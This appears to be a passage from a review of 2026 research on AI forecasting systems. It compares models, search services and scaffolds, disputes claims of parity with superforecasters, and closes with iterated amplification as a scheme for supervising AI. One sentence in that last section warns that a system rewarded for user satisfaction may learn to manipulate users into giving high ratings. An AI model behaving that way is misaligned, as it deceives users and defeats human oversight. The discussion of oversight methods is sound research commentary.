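This is the closest available match to an equal-computation control, but it tests a mild form of decomposition. The related questions of Yuan and colleagues, which reverse the original question or change its threshold, call for much the same research as the original. The sub-questions of Bosse and colleagues, such as those about a launch licence or an engine test, require different research. If decomposition helps by uncovering facts that a forecaster would otherwise overlook, these sub-questions had a better chance of helping. Nobody has compared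 sub-questions of this kind with repeated runs.

Forecasts on the related questions also depended strongly on wording. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites, with the same events and search tool. That gap is almost three times the gain from sub-questions in the FutureSearch experiment. After the small model had read the whole group of related questions, the score on the opposites was 0.141.

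## How much accuracy comes from the model, the search and the scaffold

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of a scaffold and kept the model the same. Work from 2026 lets us compare how much forecasts improve with a different model, search service or scaffold. Two studies made this comparison under controlled conditions. Tournament records and surveys cover many more systems, but they make the causes much harder to separate.

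### Four models in six scaffolds

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on the same questions in up to six scaffolds each, for 23 combinations. Every combination used the same search tool, and each scaffold kept its official prompt. The questions came from the day's news and resolved the next day, so the answers did not yet exist when the models were asked.

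ReAct, the simplest scaffold, uses a single agent, and the multi-agent baseline divides the work among several. OpenClaw, DeerFlow and MiroFlow are general research tools, and Branchus is the forecasting part of the researchers' own system, EvoForesight. The table gives Brier scores on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | OpenClaw | DeerFlow | MiroFlow | Branchus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
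| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.346 | 0.343 | 0.356 | 0.354 | 0.351 | 0.336 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.340 | 0.342 | 0.346 | – | 0.370 | 0.332 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.350 | 0.340 | 0.363 | 0.371 | 0.351 | 0.341 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.352 | 0.360 | 0.331 |

These scores are higher than those in other studies, probably because each one sums the squared errors for every answer option. With two options, that doubles the usual score.

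The multi-agent baseline beat ReAct with two models and lost to it with the other two. Its average score was slightly worse, at 0.350 compared with 0.348 for ReAct. Chen and colleagues also calculated an overall rating from head-to-head comparisons, which includes numeric questions. On this rating, the multi-agent baseline scored higher than ReAct by 3.6 points with Qwen, 2.8 with DeepSeek and 1.6 with GPT, but 0.4 lower with Claude. The 23 ratings ranged from 40.7 to 62.2, so even the largest of these gains is modest.

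Chance could explain most of these differences. The published accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests there were 256 multiple-choice questions. If two systems' forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, the variance formula from the previous section gives a standard error of up to about 0.012 on this doubled scale. Three of the four gaps between ReAct and the multi-agent baseline are smaller than that, and the fourth, Claude's loss of 0.021, is less than two standard errors.

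The model and the scaffold mattered about equally. Leaving Branchus aside, changing the scaffold moved the Brier score by 0.013 to 0.031, depending on the model, and changing the model moved it by 0.015 to 0.036, depending on the scaffold. But all four models were strong and recent. The model would probably have mattered much more if the test had included GPT-4o.

The best scaffold also depended on the model. OpenClaw had the highest rating of the five general scaffolds with Claude, but the second-lowest with Qwen. MiroFlow with GPT-5.6 Sol ranked last of all 23 combinations, and its error on numeric questions was nearly four times that of the next worst. MiroFlow ranked sixth with DeepSeek, so the bad result looks more like a malfunction than a general weakness of the scaffold.

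Branchus had the highest overall rating with every model, beating the best alternative by 0.5 to 10.7 points. It has a scheduler that splits each question into research tasks, a searcher that carries them out and a critic that checks the results. A separate team of agents then reads the research and makes the forecast. Sub-questions may not explain Branchus's lead, because the researchers had also trained it on resolved questions and given it "skills", which are written instructions such as which websites to consult for a certain type of question. They wrote some of the skills by hand, and a model extracted the rest from records of earlier forecasts.

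Those advantages could account for much of the lead. On another set of questions, the learned skills improved Branchus's Brier score from 0.135 to 0.122, and more than half the gain came from the first 88 records. On varied questions, the skills led the agents to search slightly more, and the average error of their numeric forecasts fell from 3.4% to 2.3%. On questions built from a template, the skills cut tool calls from 32 to 18 with no loss of accuracy. To isolate the effect of the scaffold, the researchers would have to run Branchus without training or skills on the same questions as the other five.

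Results on FutureX, the weekly benchmark, also suggest that a good system can make up for a weaker model. In mid-August 2026, Branchus ranked first using GLM-5.1, a system built on the small model Qwen-3-A3B ranked third, and GPT-5.5 with ordinary search ranked ninth. But outside teams can train and adjust their systems for FutureX, so the ranking does not separate the effects of scaffolding and training either.

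### The same evidence for every model

When each system runs its own searches, its score depends on both what it finds and how well it reasons. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) separated the two by recording search results before the outcomes were known. In September 2026, the researchers chose 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi that would close within two weeks and had market prices from 10% to 90%.

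Every two days, a language model wrote up to four queries per question, covering the source that would settle the question, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons the likely outcome might not occur. The researchers sent these queries to four commercial search services and stored the results. Once 144 of the questions had resolved, the researchers gave the stored results to language models in date order and had the models forecast as if the events had not yet happened.

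Storing the evidence let the researchers change one part of the system at a time. The table shows Brier scores for the last forecast before each event. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the model is Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the search service is Tavily, and the model keeps notes from one forecast to the next.

| What changed | Brier scores | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Search | With search 0.218; without 0.300 | 0.082 |
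| Search service | Parallel 0.212; Exa 0.213; Tavily 0.218; Serper 0.255 | 0.043 |
| Model | GPT-5.6 Terra 0.217; Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.218; DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 0.220; Claude Sonnet 5 0.244 | 0.027 |
| Memory | Notes 0.218; previous forecast only 0.221; all earlier evidence 0.227; none 0.230; keyword search of earlier evidence 0.249 | 0.031 |

Having search at all made the largest difference. The other three models improved by 0.035 to 0.043 with search. Without search, none of the four beat a constant forecast of 50%.

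Tao and colleagues conclude that the choice of search service can matter more than the choice of model, but that comparison depends on one poor result in each group. Without Serper, the range among search services falls from 0.043 to 0.006, and without Claude Sonnet 5, the range among models falls from 0.027 to 0.003. A more cautious reading is that most options were about equally good, and that using the one poor search service or the one poor model hurt accuracy.

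Serper may have done badly because the models in the test could not open pages themselves. It returns Google's ranked results, while Tavily and Parallel return page content or excerpts chosen for the query. An agent that can read the full pages might lose much less by using Serper. The other three services did about equally well even though they found different material. About four in five of the pages that the four services returned came from only one of them.

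Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports similar findings from the spring 2026 tournament. Metaculus ran eleven DeepSeek-R1 bots with different search arrangements, including one with no research. The best two, which used Perplexity and AskNews, averaged 3.47 and 3.23 points per question. The confidence interval for the AskNews bot overlapped those of all but three other bots, two of which used Exa. Exa had been among the best services in the test by Tao and colleagues, so results seem to depend on how a system uses a service as well as on the service itself.

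The memory row tests one part of the scaffold. Notes gave the best score, but the only significant loss of accuracy on the last forecast came from keyword search. Notes made the forecasts steadier and used half as much input text as rereading everything, but they could also preserve a mistake. Before Norges Bank raised rates in September, the notes kept their emphasis on low inflation, and all four models lowered their forecasts of a rate rise while the market price climbed.

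### Missing facts and misread facts

The market price scored 0.176, and every model did significantly worse. The traders had an advantage, since they could use information outside the stored search results. Averaging the models' forecasts did not help, as the mean forecast scored 0.219. A mix that gave the market 80% of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone. In the study by Halawi and colleagues, a mix with the same weights had improved on the human crowd.

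The average of the four models' forecasts was about as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its discrimination. Recalibration could therefore do little to close the gap. The models needed either to get more information or to make better use of the information they had.

To find out whether the models had missed information or misread it, Tao and colleagues examined 111 cases, from 49 questions, in which the models trailed the market by more than 0.1. They told Gemini 3.8 Flash the outcome and had it look for a fact that would have improved the forecast, then check whether the models had seen that fact. Gemini attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had missed as to information they had misread.

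One misreading involved a question about whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All the models had information that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three of them still put the chance at 43% to 60%, while the market price implied 6%. In a case of missing information, all four search services returned sales projections of at most 46,000 copies for a new album. The market price implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. Tao and colleagues group this case with others where the signal was in sales trackers or data dashboards rather than in text that search engines index.

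The threefold difference is a rough estimate. A model that knows the outcome can easily find a fact that seems decisive in hindsight. Traders also did much better than the models in these cases, so in many of them the traders probably knew something extra. But the method counted a case as a misreading whenever the models had seen the fact, even if the fact was also available elsewhere, which should have pushed the estimate the other way by increasing the share of misreadings.

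These findings suggest that sub-questions might help by prompting searches for missing facts. The most common problem was that a fact was public but missing from the results, usually because another search service had it or because nobody had searched for it. A sub-question about weekly album sales could lead to a search for those figures, while dividing the probability into parts would not. But the standard queries already covered base rates and counterarguments, and Tao and colleagues did not test whether adding sub-questions would have uncovered more facts.

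### Searching after the event

Tao and colleagues also checked whether they needed to record the search results in advance. For 60 questions, they repeated two of the original queries after the outcome was known, using each service's date filter to exclude later pages. They then used a language model to look for results that came close to stating the outcome.

| Search results | Questions with the outcome revealed | Gemini's Brier score |
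|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the event | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, filtered by date afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, filtered by date afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered by date afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the first row is mostly false alarms and outcomes that were already nearly certain. Exa's filter let through undated results, which made up 61% of the results it returned. The figure for Serper is close to the 41% that El Lahib and colleagues found when testing Google's date filter on other questions.

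Leakage on this scale can distort comparisons between search services as well as inflate scores. Exa seemed to beat Tavily by 0.057 in the later searches, but the two were almost equal with the results recorded in advance. Someone relying on a retrospective test could therefore choose the service that leaked most.

### Fixed-prompt bots in the Metaculus tournaments

The simple bots that Metaculus enters in its own tournaments differ mainly in the language model they use. Their shared prompt has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes, and then a single probability. It does not have the model assign probabilities to the scenarios, so each forecast is holistic.

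| Tournament | Best fixed-prompt bot's model | Rank | Number of bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | GPT-4o | 4 | 55 |
| Q4 2024 | o1-preview | 6 | 44 |
| Q1 2025 | o1 | 1 | 45 |
| Q2 2025 | o3 | 2 | 96 |
| Fall 2025 | – | 14 | 134 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 18 | 173 |

Metaculus concluded after the second quarter of 2025 that the model mattered more than the scaffold. No fixed-prompt bot reached the top ten in spring 2026, and Metaculus then wrote that models had become much better at using scaffolds.

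The ranks alone don't support either conclusion, because the competitors often used different models. In early 2025, most of them avoided o1 and o3 because of the cost, so the fixed-prompt bots had a better model as well as a simpler scaffold. In spring 2026, other teams had the advantage because they could switch to newer models, while Metaculus left its bots unchanged all season. The ten highest-ranked bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. The field had also grown, and 18th of 173 is a higher relative position than 6th of 44.

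Comparisons between bots with the same model are more informative. In the first quarter of 2025, Wilson and Bash compared Twsummerbot, which let GPT-4o choose and use tools, with the fixed-prompt GPT-4o bot. Twsummerbot averaged 5.5 points per question and came eighth of 45, while the fixed-prompt bot averaged −5.5 and came 44th. Their confidence intervals did not overlap. But Wilson and Bash singled out Twsummerbot because it was exceptional, and some other prize winners only slightly outscored the fixed-prompt bot with the same model.

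*AI forecasting in 2026* makes a similar comparison for fall 2025. The top five bots with more elaborate scaffolds beat the corresponding simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is equivalent to about nine months of model progress. The full range is roughly 6 to 12 months. The estimate is probably too high for a typical scaffold, because some of the top five of 134 bots ranked that high partly through luck.

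Changing a model's settings can have an effect of about the same size. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 with the standard setting, using the same prompt. Metaculus tested eight such pairs, and the version with more reasoning scored higher in all of them. A fair comparison of scaffolds therefore has to give each one the same model and the same amount of reasoning.

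### Surveys of bot makers

After each tournament, Metaculus asks bot makers how their systems work and compares the answers with the bots' scores. In spring 2026, it tested 33 features using about 40 bots. Four had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The table shows the features most relevant here, with the fall 2025 correlations from *AI forecasting in 2026* where it gives them.

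| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 | Spring p-value | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 makes the final forecast | – | +0.42 | 0.007 | 0.24 |
| Checks similar questions or markets | – | +0.34 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Hours spent on development | +0.08 | +0.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Researches sub-questions | – | +0.24 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
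| Calculates base rates explicitly | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Caps forecasts at a maximum and minimum | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Considers scenarios explicitly | – | −0.10 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Combines several forecasts | – | −0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Pushes forecasts away from 50% | – | −0.30 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

The correlation for sub-questions is positive, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.51. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.24 would take more than 130 bots, even if sub-questions were the only feature tested. The FutureSearch experiment's result was also positive, but neither result separates the effect of sub-questions from that of extra research.

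Capping shows how unstable these correlations are. It had the strongest correlation with success among the fall prize winners, so it looked like useful advice, but it had no correlation with success in spring. The samples differ, since the fall figure covers only winners. But the strongest of many noisy correlations usually shrinks in a new sample anyway, because it was probably the strongest partly by luck.

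The samples also overrepresent successful bots. Prize winners had to answer the survey and others did not, so 30 of the 48 tournament entrants who responded in spring had won a prize, compared with 37 of all 133 participating bot owners. This can obscure the benefit of a useful method. Suppose researching sub-questions and testing carefully both help a bot win. A winner that did not research sub-questions probably won by testing carefully, so a comparison among winners would understate how much researching sub-questions helps.

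Differences in money and effort can create a correlation where there is no effect. In fall 2025, the top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question and the bottom half about $0.50. A team with a larger budget can afford a better model, more searches and more sub-questions at the same time. The GPT-5.4 result could partly reflect effort, because anyone who switched models during the season was still working on their bot.

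Averaging runs helped in controlled tests, so the negative correlation for combining forecasts is a good reason not to treat any of these correlations as causal. The bots that combined forecasts probably differed from the others in some other way, or the result was due to chance.

According to the *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026), scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models. This may be true, but part of the effect would appear even if scaffolds were no better than before. In fall 2025, 34 of the 39 respondents used a frontier model, and when models are nearly all alike, the remaining differences in score have to come from something else.

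### What bot makers say about complexity

Metaculus also published 37 bot makers' answers about what others should learn from them. Few had run controlled tests, so their explanations are mostly guesses, but they describe failures that the correlations cannot show.

One bot maker came 20th in fall 2025 with a simple system that used two search services and three model forecasts. Before the spring season, the maker added wider searches, a new way of combining forecasts, a step that pushed forecasts away from 50%, a blend with the crowd forecast and a rule against forecasting when the research was thin. The bot fell to about 63rd. The maker had not tested the additions separately but suspected that the last one had made the bot miss questions.

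Another bot began with 13 roles for language models, including supporters, opponents and subject experts. These roles added cost and delay without a matching gain in accuracy, and the bot did better after its maker reduced them to two models with fixed weights. The maker had also switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and thought this had helped more than any change to the prompts.

One bot maker found that a single agent's reasoning became less coherent as it made more searches. Handing tasks to sub-agents avoided this, but the main agent could then rely too much on their answers. Another bot maker thought it was a mistake to use the same model to split up the research and to make the final forecast, and reported better results after using a different model for each.

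Several bot makers described losses unrelated to forecasting method. One lost 90 points because the bot had not been told to assume that the event in the question had yet to happen. The maker of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source entry in the spring tournament, attributed an 80-point loss on one question to a unit mix-up and a loss of about 150 points to ten missed questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Only 66 points separated ninth place from tenth in that tournament.

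## The dispute over parity with superforecasters

At the end of 2025, superforecasters still ranked first on ForecastBench, and the Metaculus Pros had outscored the bots in every comparison. Both leads almost vanished in 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The highest-ranked of them, Cassi, generates sub-questions. Critics replied that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the AI systems had access to market prices.

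### How the gap closed

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that in January 2026 the best AI systems trailed the superforecasters' median forecast by 0.017 on the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Entries from xAI and Cassi, which had very different designs, shared second place.

xAI gave a preview version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, web search, a search of posts on X and a Python interpreter. The model made eight forecasts, and xAI submitted their average.

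Cassi's system first generates sub-questions and search queries, fetches current material through the search service Tavily, and filters it for relevance and date. Several models (o3 and GPT-5 in that version) then forecast the question, and another model analyses their reasoning and writes the final forecast. On market questions, if this forecast differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews it and may change it. This "crowd adjustment" improved the score by nearly 0.01. If that figure refers to the overall score, the gain on market questions alone was nearly 0.02, because they count for half.

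The best AI score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, and Bastani and colleagues still projected parity for November 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* on 16 July. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Cassi and one anonymous entry also ranked above superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers the market-question result significant because those questions often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up data and base rates.

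### What the p-values show

For each leading entry, the institute tested the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If the Google DeepMind entry were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 14% of the time. None of the four p-values is low enough to reject equal accuracy.

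The results do not establish equality either. A p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors, presumably in the superforecasters' favour, and the data would also fit a true gap of three standard errors. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, compared with 521 dataset questions. The overall score is a simple average of the two category scores, so one market question carries as much weight as about nine dataset questions.

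### A human benchmark from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares the announcement to a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the institute concedes Good Judgment's central point. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and warns that the statistical link to newer questions grows less reliable over time.

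Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, with little updating. That is partly wrong, because Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss one another's forecasts about halfway through. Good Judgment's criticism of the group's size is fairer. The company estimates in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that about eight superforecasters answered each question, while even its basic commissions use at least 16, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. A full team might therefore beat the 2024 benchmark, though nobody has measured by how much.

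The difficulty adjustment matters because some topics are much harder to forecast than others. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude models the same prediction-market questions without search. The models' overall Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.192, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. A change in the mix of topics could easily affect scores more than a real difference between forecasters.

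For market questions, the adjustment uses the market's own Brier score. Dominus found that this does not completely remove the effect of question difficulty, because forecasters compare better with the market on questions where the price is near 50%. However, correcting for the mix of questions that the superforecasters answered changed their score by only 0.0006. The adjustment also assumes that market prices were as accurate in 2026 as in 2024. If the markets have improved, beating them by a given amount has become harder, and the comparison is unfair to the newer AI systems.

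The published scores on market questions seem to show the superforecasters getting worse. The figures below use the Brier Index, where higher is better.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters' forecasts had not changed since 2024. Their index fell because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions before converting the score, and the newer questions were harder. Converting back to Brier scores removes this effect. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 in both April and August. The best AI system trailed the market by about 0.002 in April, and Cassi beat it by 0.022 in August, so the AI improvement is not an artefact of the scale.

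### Many entries, one human score

Another objection is that AI developers get many attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant in one of the institute's surveys who expected that, with enough evaluations, an AI system would eventually pass the human score by chance. Suppose 20 systems are all truly worse than the superforecasters by one standard error. Each has a 16% chance of appearing ahead, and if their errors were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did.

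Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but three had dropped below them by mid-April as more questions resolved, so their early lead may have been luck. The July result is harder to attribute to luck because 17 systems were ahead of the superforecasters. The institute also reports that early rankings are usually stable.

Those 17 results are not independent, though, because every system is compared with the same human score. If the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, all the systems look better. New human forecasts can reduce that uncertainty in a way that more AI entries cannot. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

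### Who copies the market price?

Good Judgment argues that a high score on ForecastBench's market questions may reveal little about a system's own forecasting, because the benchmark supplies a market price with each question. In 2025, GPT-4.5 nearly copied those prices, and an outside team's system could also look up the live price when it submits its forecasts.

The superforecasters also had market prices. Dominus found prices on all 90 market questions in the human set, and some superforecasters mentioned them in their explanations. Access to a price therefore does not by itself explain why an AI system would overtake the humans. Access to a live price might explain it, because the live price is about ten days newer than the supplied one, but superforecasters could also visit the market websites.

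Some entries stay very close to the market price. The anonymous entry red-lizard was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of its market forecasts. But about half of these questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. If the market gives an event a 1% chance, an independent forecaster will often say 1% too. A match on a question priced near 50% would be much stronger evidence of copying.

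Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market in the test and wrote that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 cut, holding at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. That example is thin evidence because a 93% forecast for an event that happens already has a Brier score of only 0.005, so raising it to 100% barely improves the score. The Federal Reserve also schedules only eight decisions a year, which is too few to distinguish skill from luck.

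### Did 442 forecasters really do worse than the price they saw?

Dominus analyzed 527 ForecastBench forecasters, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, to measure what they add to the market price. For each question, Dominus subtracted the market's squared error from the forecaster's, then resampled each forecaster's questions 2,000 times to get a confidence interval for the average difference. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

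Dominus describes the 442 as scoring worse than the price they were "handed", but it compared them with a later price. ForecastBench records the price in the prompt ten days before forecasts are due, while Dominus used the price on the due date. Over 3,175 questions, the older price scored 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. A system that copied the price in its prompt would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the test's benchmark, and with enough questions it would count as significantly worse than the market.

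Some of the 442 entries were probably not given market prices, since ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without them and the analysis seems to include both versions. Many of the entries are also old models with basic prompts, so the 84% failure rate is weak evidence about the best systems.

Matched runs of ForecastBench's own models, with and without the price in the prompt, give better evidence about how they use prices. The typical score on the Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models typically made a good forecast worse by changing it.

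Two forecasters came closest to beating the due-date price. A negative difference means the forecaster scored better than the market.

| Forecaster | Difference in Brier score | 95% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi, May 2026 version | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

The finding that nobody significantly beat the market depends on the correction for multiple comparisons. Dominus seems to have corrected for winners and losers separately. If so, a lone winner would need a p-value below 0.0001, but 2,000 resamples cannot produce one below 0.0005, so the test could not have detected a lone winner, however good. Correcting for both directions together would have made the results for Cassi and the superforecasters significant, because hundreds of clear losers relax the threshold. That would be too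 lenient, since the losers provide no evidence about the winners.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for the superforecasters and Cassi because other people had already named them. This holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but not for Cassi. The institute named Cassi because it led the same leaderboard, largely on the same questions, so its p-value of 0.004 is too low.

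The table also shows how uncertain the claim of parity is. Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047 on market questions, but if the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a Cassi lead of 0.029 to a superforecaster lead of 0.020. The data therefore cannot rule out a superforecaster lead on these questions as large as the overall gap in January.

Vaticinus Research, a company that develops forecasting systems, used a different measure in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It first predicted outcomes from the market price alone, then added a forecaster's probabilities and measured how much the predictions improved. Adding superforecasters' forecasts raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 9% on average. Adding a frontier model's forecasts raised it by about 0.1%, and newer models did no better than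 older ones.

The human figure comes from one round, with 23 superforecasters and 56 questions. The model figure covers 25 rounds but comes mostly from ForecastBench's own runs with standard prompts, not complete systems like Cassi. Outside systems with search tools seemed to add slightly more, though the company calls that result fragile. These results suggest that frontier models with simple prompts add little to a market price, but the evidence on good scaffolds is still unsettled.

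### Bots and Pros in 2026

The Metaculus contests avoid several of these problems, because bots and Pros answer the same questions and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus as evidence that Pros led by a large margin. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, showed that most of that margin had disappeared in the spring results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) was published on 1 December.

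| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot team's average score against the Pro team | −1.25 | −0.26 |
| 95% interval | −4.87 to 2.37 | about −6.5 to 6 |
| Pros who beat every bot | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Pros in the combined top ten | 9 | 6 |

(The summer interval is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935.)

A score of −1.25 means that the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 99% as much probability as the Pros did, up from 82% a year earlier. The improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is about four standard errors, which is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of questions. The change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance.

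The Pros outscored the bot team on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The spring interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with equality or with a Pro lead of almost five points. Even that lead would be much smaller than the one in 2025.

Nine Pros beat every bot, but the Pro team only narrowly beat the bot team. Combining forecasts helped the bots, since the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. It may have helped the Pros less because they could already see and discuss one another's forecasts. The size of the bot team also matters, as a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

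Metaculus bases its individual ranking on total points, as in its Cup, so missed questions count against a bot. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, averaged 23.2 points over the 71 questions it answered, a higher average than six of the ten Pros had. Its confidence interval runs from 11 to 35, so it may have been lucky. Cassi came 14th in the combined ranking with an average of 17.4, while the ten Pros' averages ranged from 18.6 to 25.3. The Cassi version tested was probably older than the one that topped ForecastBench, and its confidence interval overlaps with the Pros' intervals.

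Bots have also risen in the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes was first, Cassi fourth and Mantic fifth, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

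Together, the contests show that the best AI systems are now close to selected human experts on short-term questions with clear resolution criteria. The Metaculus result is the stronger evidence because both sides answered the same questions. However, that result is for a team of bots, and several Pros still beat every individual bot in summer.

Parity may not extend to conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a stock-market crash if the Democrats win an election. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treats parity as settled for ordinary forecasts but reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he interviewed thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these. The weakness matters for decomposition because the formulas for chains and scenarios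 require conditional probabilities.

### Why Cassi's rank is not evidence for sub-questions

Cassi generated sub-questions both in January, when it trailed the superforecasters by 0.017, and in July, so this step alone cannot explain its improvement between those dates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Cassi had meanwhile changed how its system gathers, organises and synthesises information, and had integrated relevant data sources better.

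xAI tied with Cassi in January by averaging eight runs of one model with basic tools, and its description mentions no sub-questions. The tie does not prove that sub-questions are useless, because the two entries used different language models. Cassi's scaffold may have compensated for weaker models, or its sub-questions may have contributed nothing. The public description of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring Metaculus tournament, covers parallel searches and repeated runs but also mentions no sub-questions. Metaculus explicitly declines to attribute the bot's success to any part of that description.

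It is unclear whether Cassi decomposes its forecasts. The published descriptions list the sub-questions alongside the search queries but include no information on whether a model answers the sub-questions. If they only guide the search, Cassi still makes a holistic forecast, like the system of Halawi and colleagues.

The crowd adjustment is the only part of Cassi with a published effect, which could be measured because Cassi entered ForecastBench both with and without it. Cassi could test its sub-questions the same way, by entering a second version that does the same amount of searching on the main question instead.

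## What the forecasting record says about decomposed AI judges

Iterated amplification, a proposal for supervising advanced AI, relies on splitting hard questions into easier ones, even when nobody can directly check the answers to the hard questions. The forecasting experiments test part of that proposal. Since 2025, several research groups have also compared decomposed and holistic judges.

### How iterated amplification works

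*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a way for a person, H, to train a model, X. To answer a hard question, H writes a sub-question and gets an answer from a copy of X. H repeats this a fixed number of times and then answers the original question. X learns to predict the answers that H reaches this way. X can then handle slightly harder questions, which makes its copies more useful to H, and the cycle repeats.

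X starts untrained, so at first it learns to answer only the questions H can answer unaided. Later, H can combine several of X's answers to answer a harder question. If each question is split into three sub-questions, five levels of splitting produce 3⁵ = 243 simple questions, but once trained, X answers the original question in one step. It doesn't have to work through the same parts, and may learn to treat the question as a whole.

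*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, because the model imitates the person and the copies working together. Developers could also have that team rate a model's outputs, and train the model to earn high ratings. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use this kind of training.

The aim is to supervise work that no unaided person can judge, such as choosing between two designs for a public transit system, an example from Christiano and colleagues. A model trained to copy human opinions would copy their mistakes, and training on results would mean waiting ten years for each new data point. Rewarding something easier to measure can go badly wrong, since a system rewarded for user-reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Under their scheme, H would compare the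 designs' usefulness, cost and risks, and split each of these further, for instance into likely ridership and the construction costs of similar projects. Christiano and colleagues also list long-term prediction as a task beyond human judgment.

The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A hand-written algorithm, rather than a person, split each problem into parts. Model X learned to solve the problems almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. But every problem had a known way to split it, so the experiments did not test whether anyone can split a messy real-world question.

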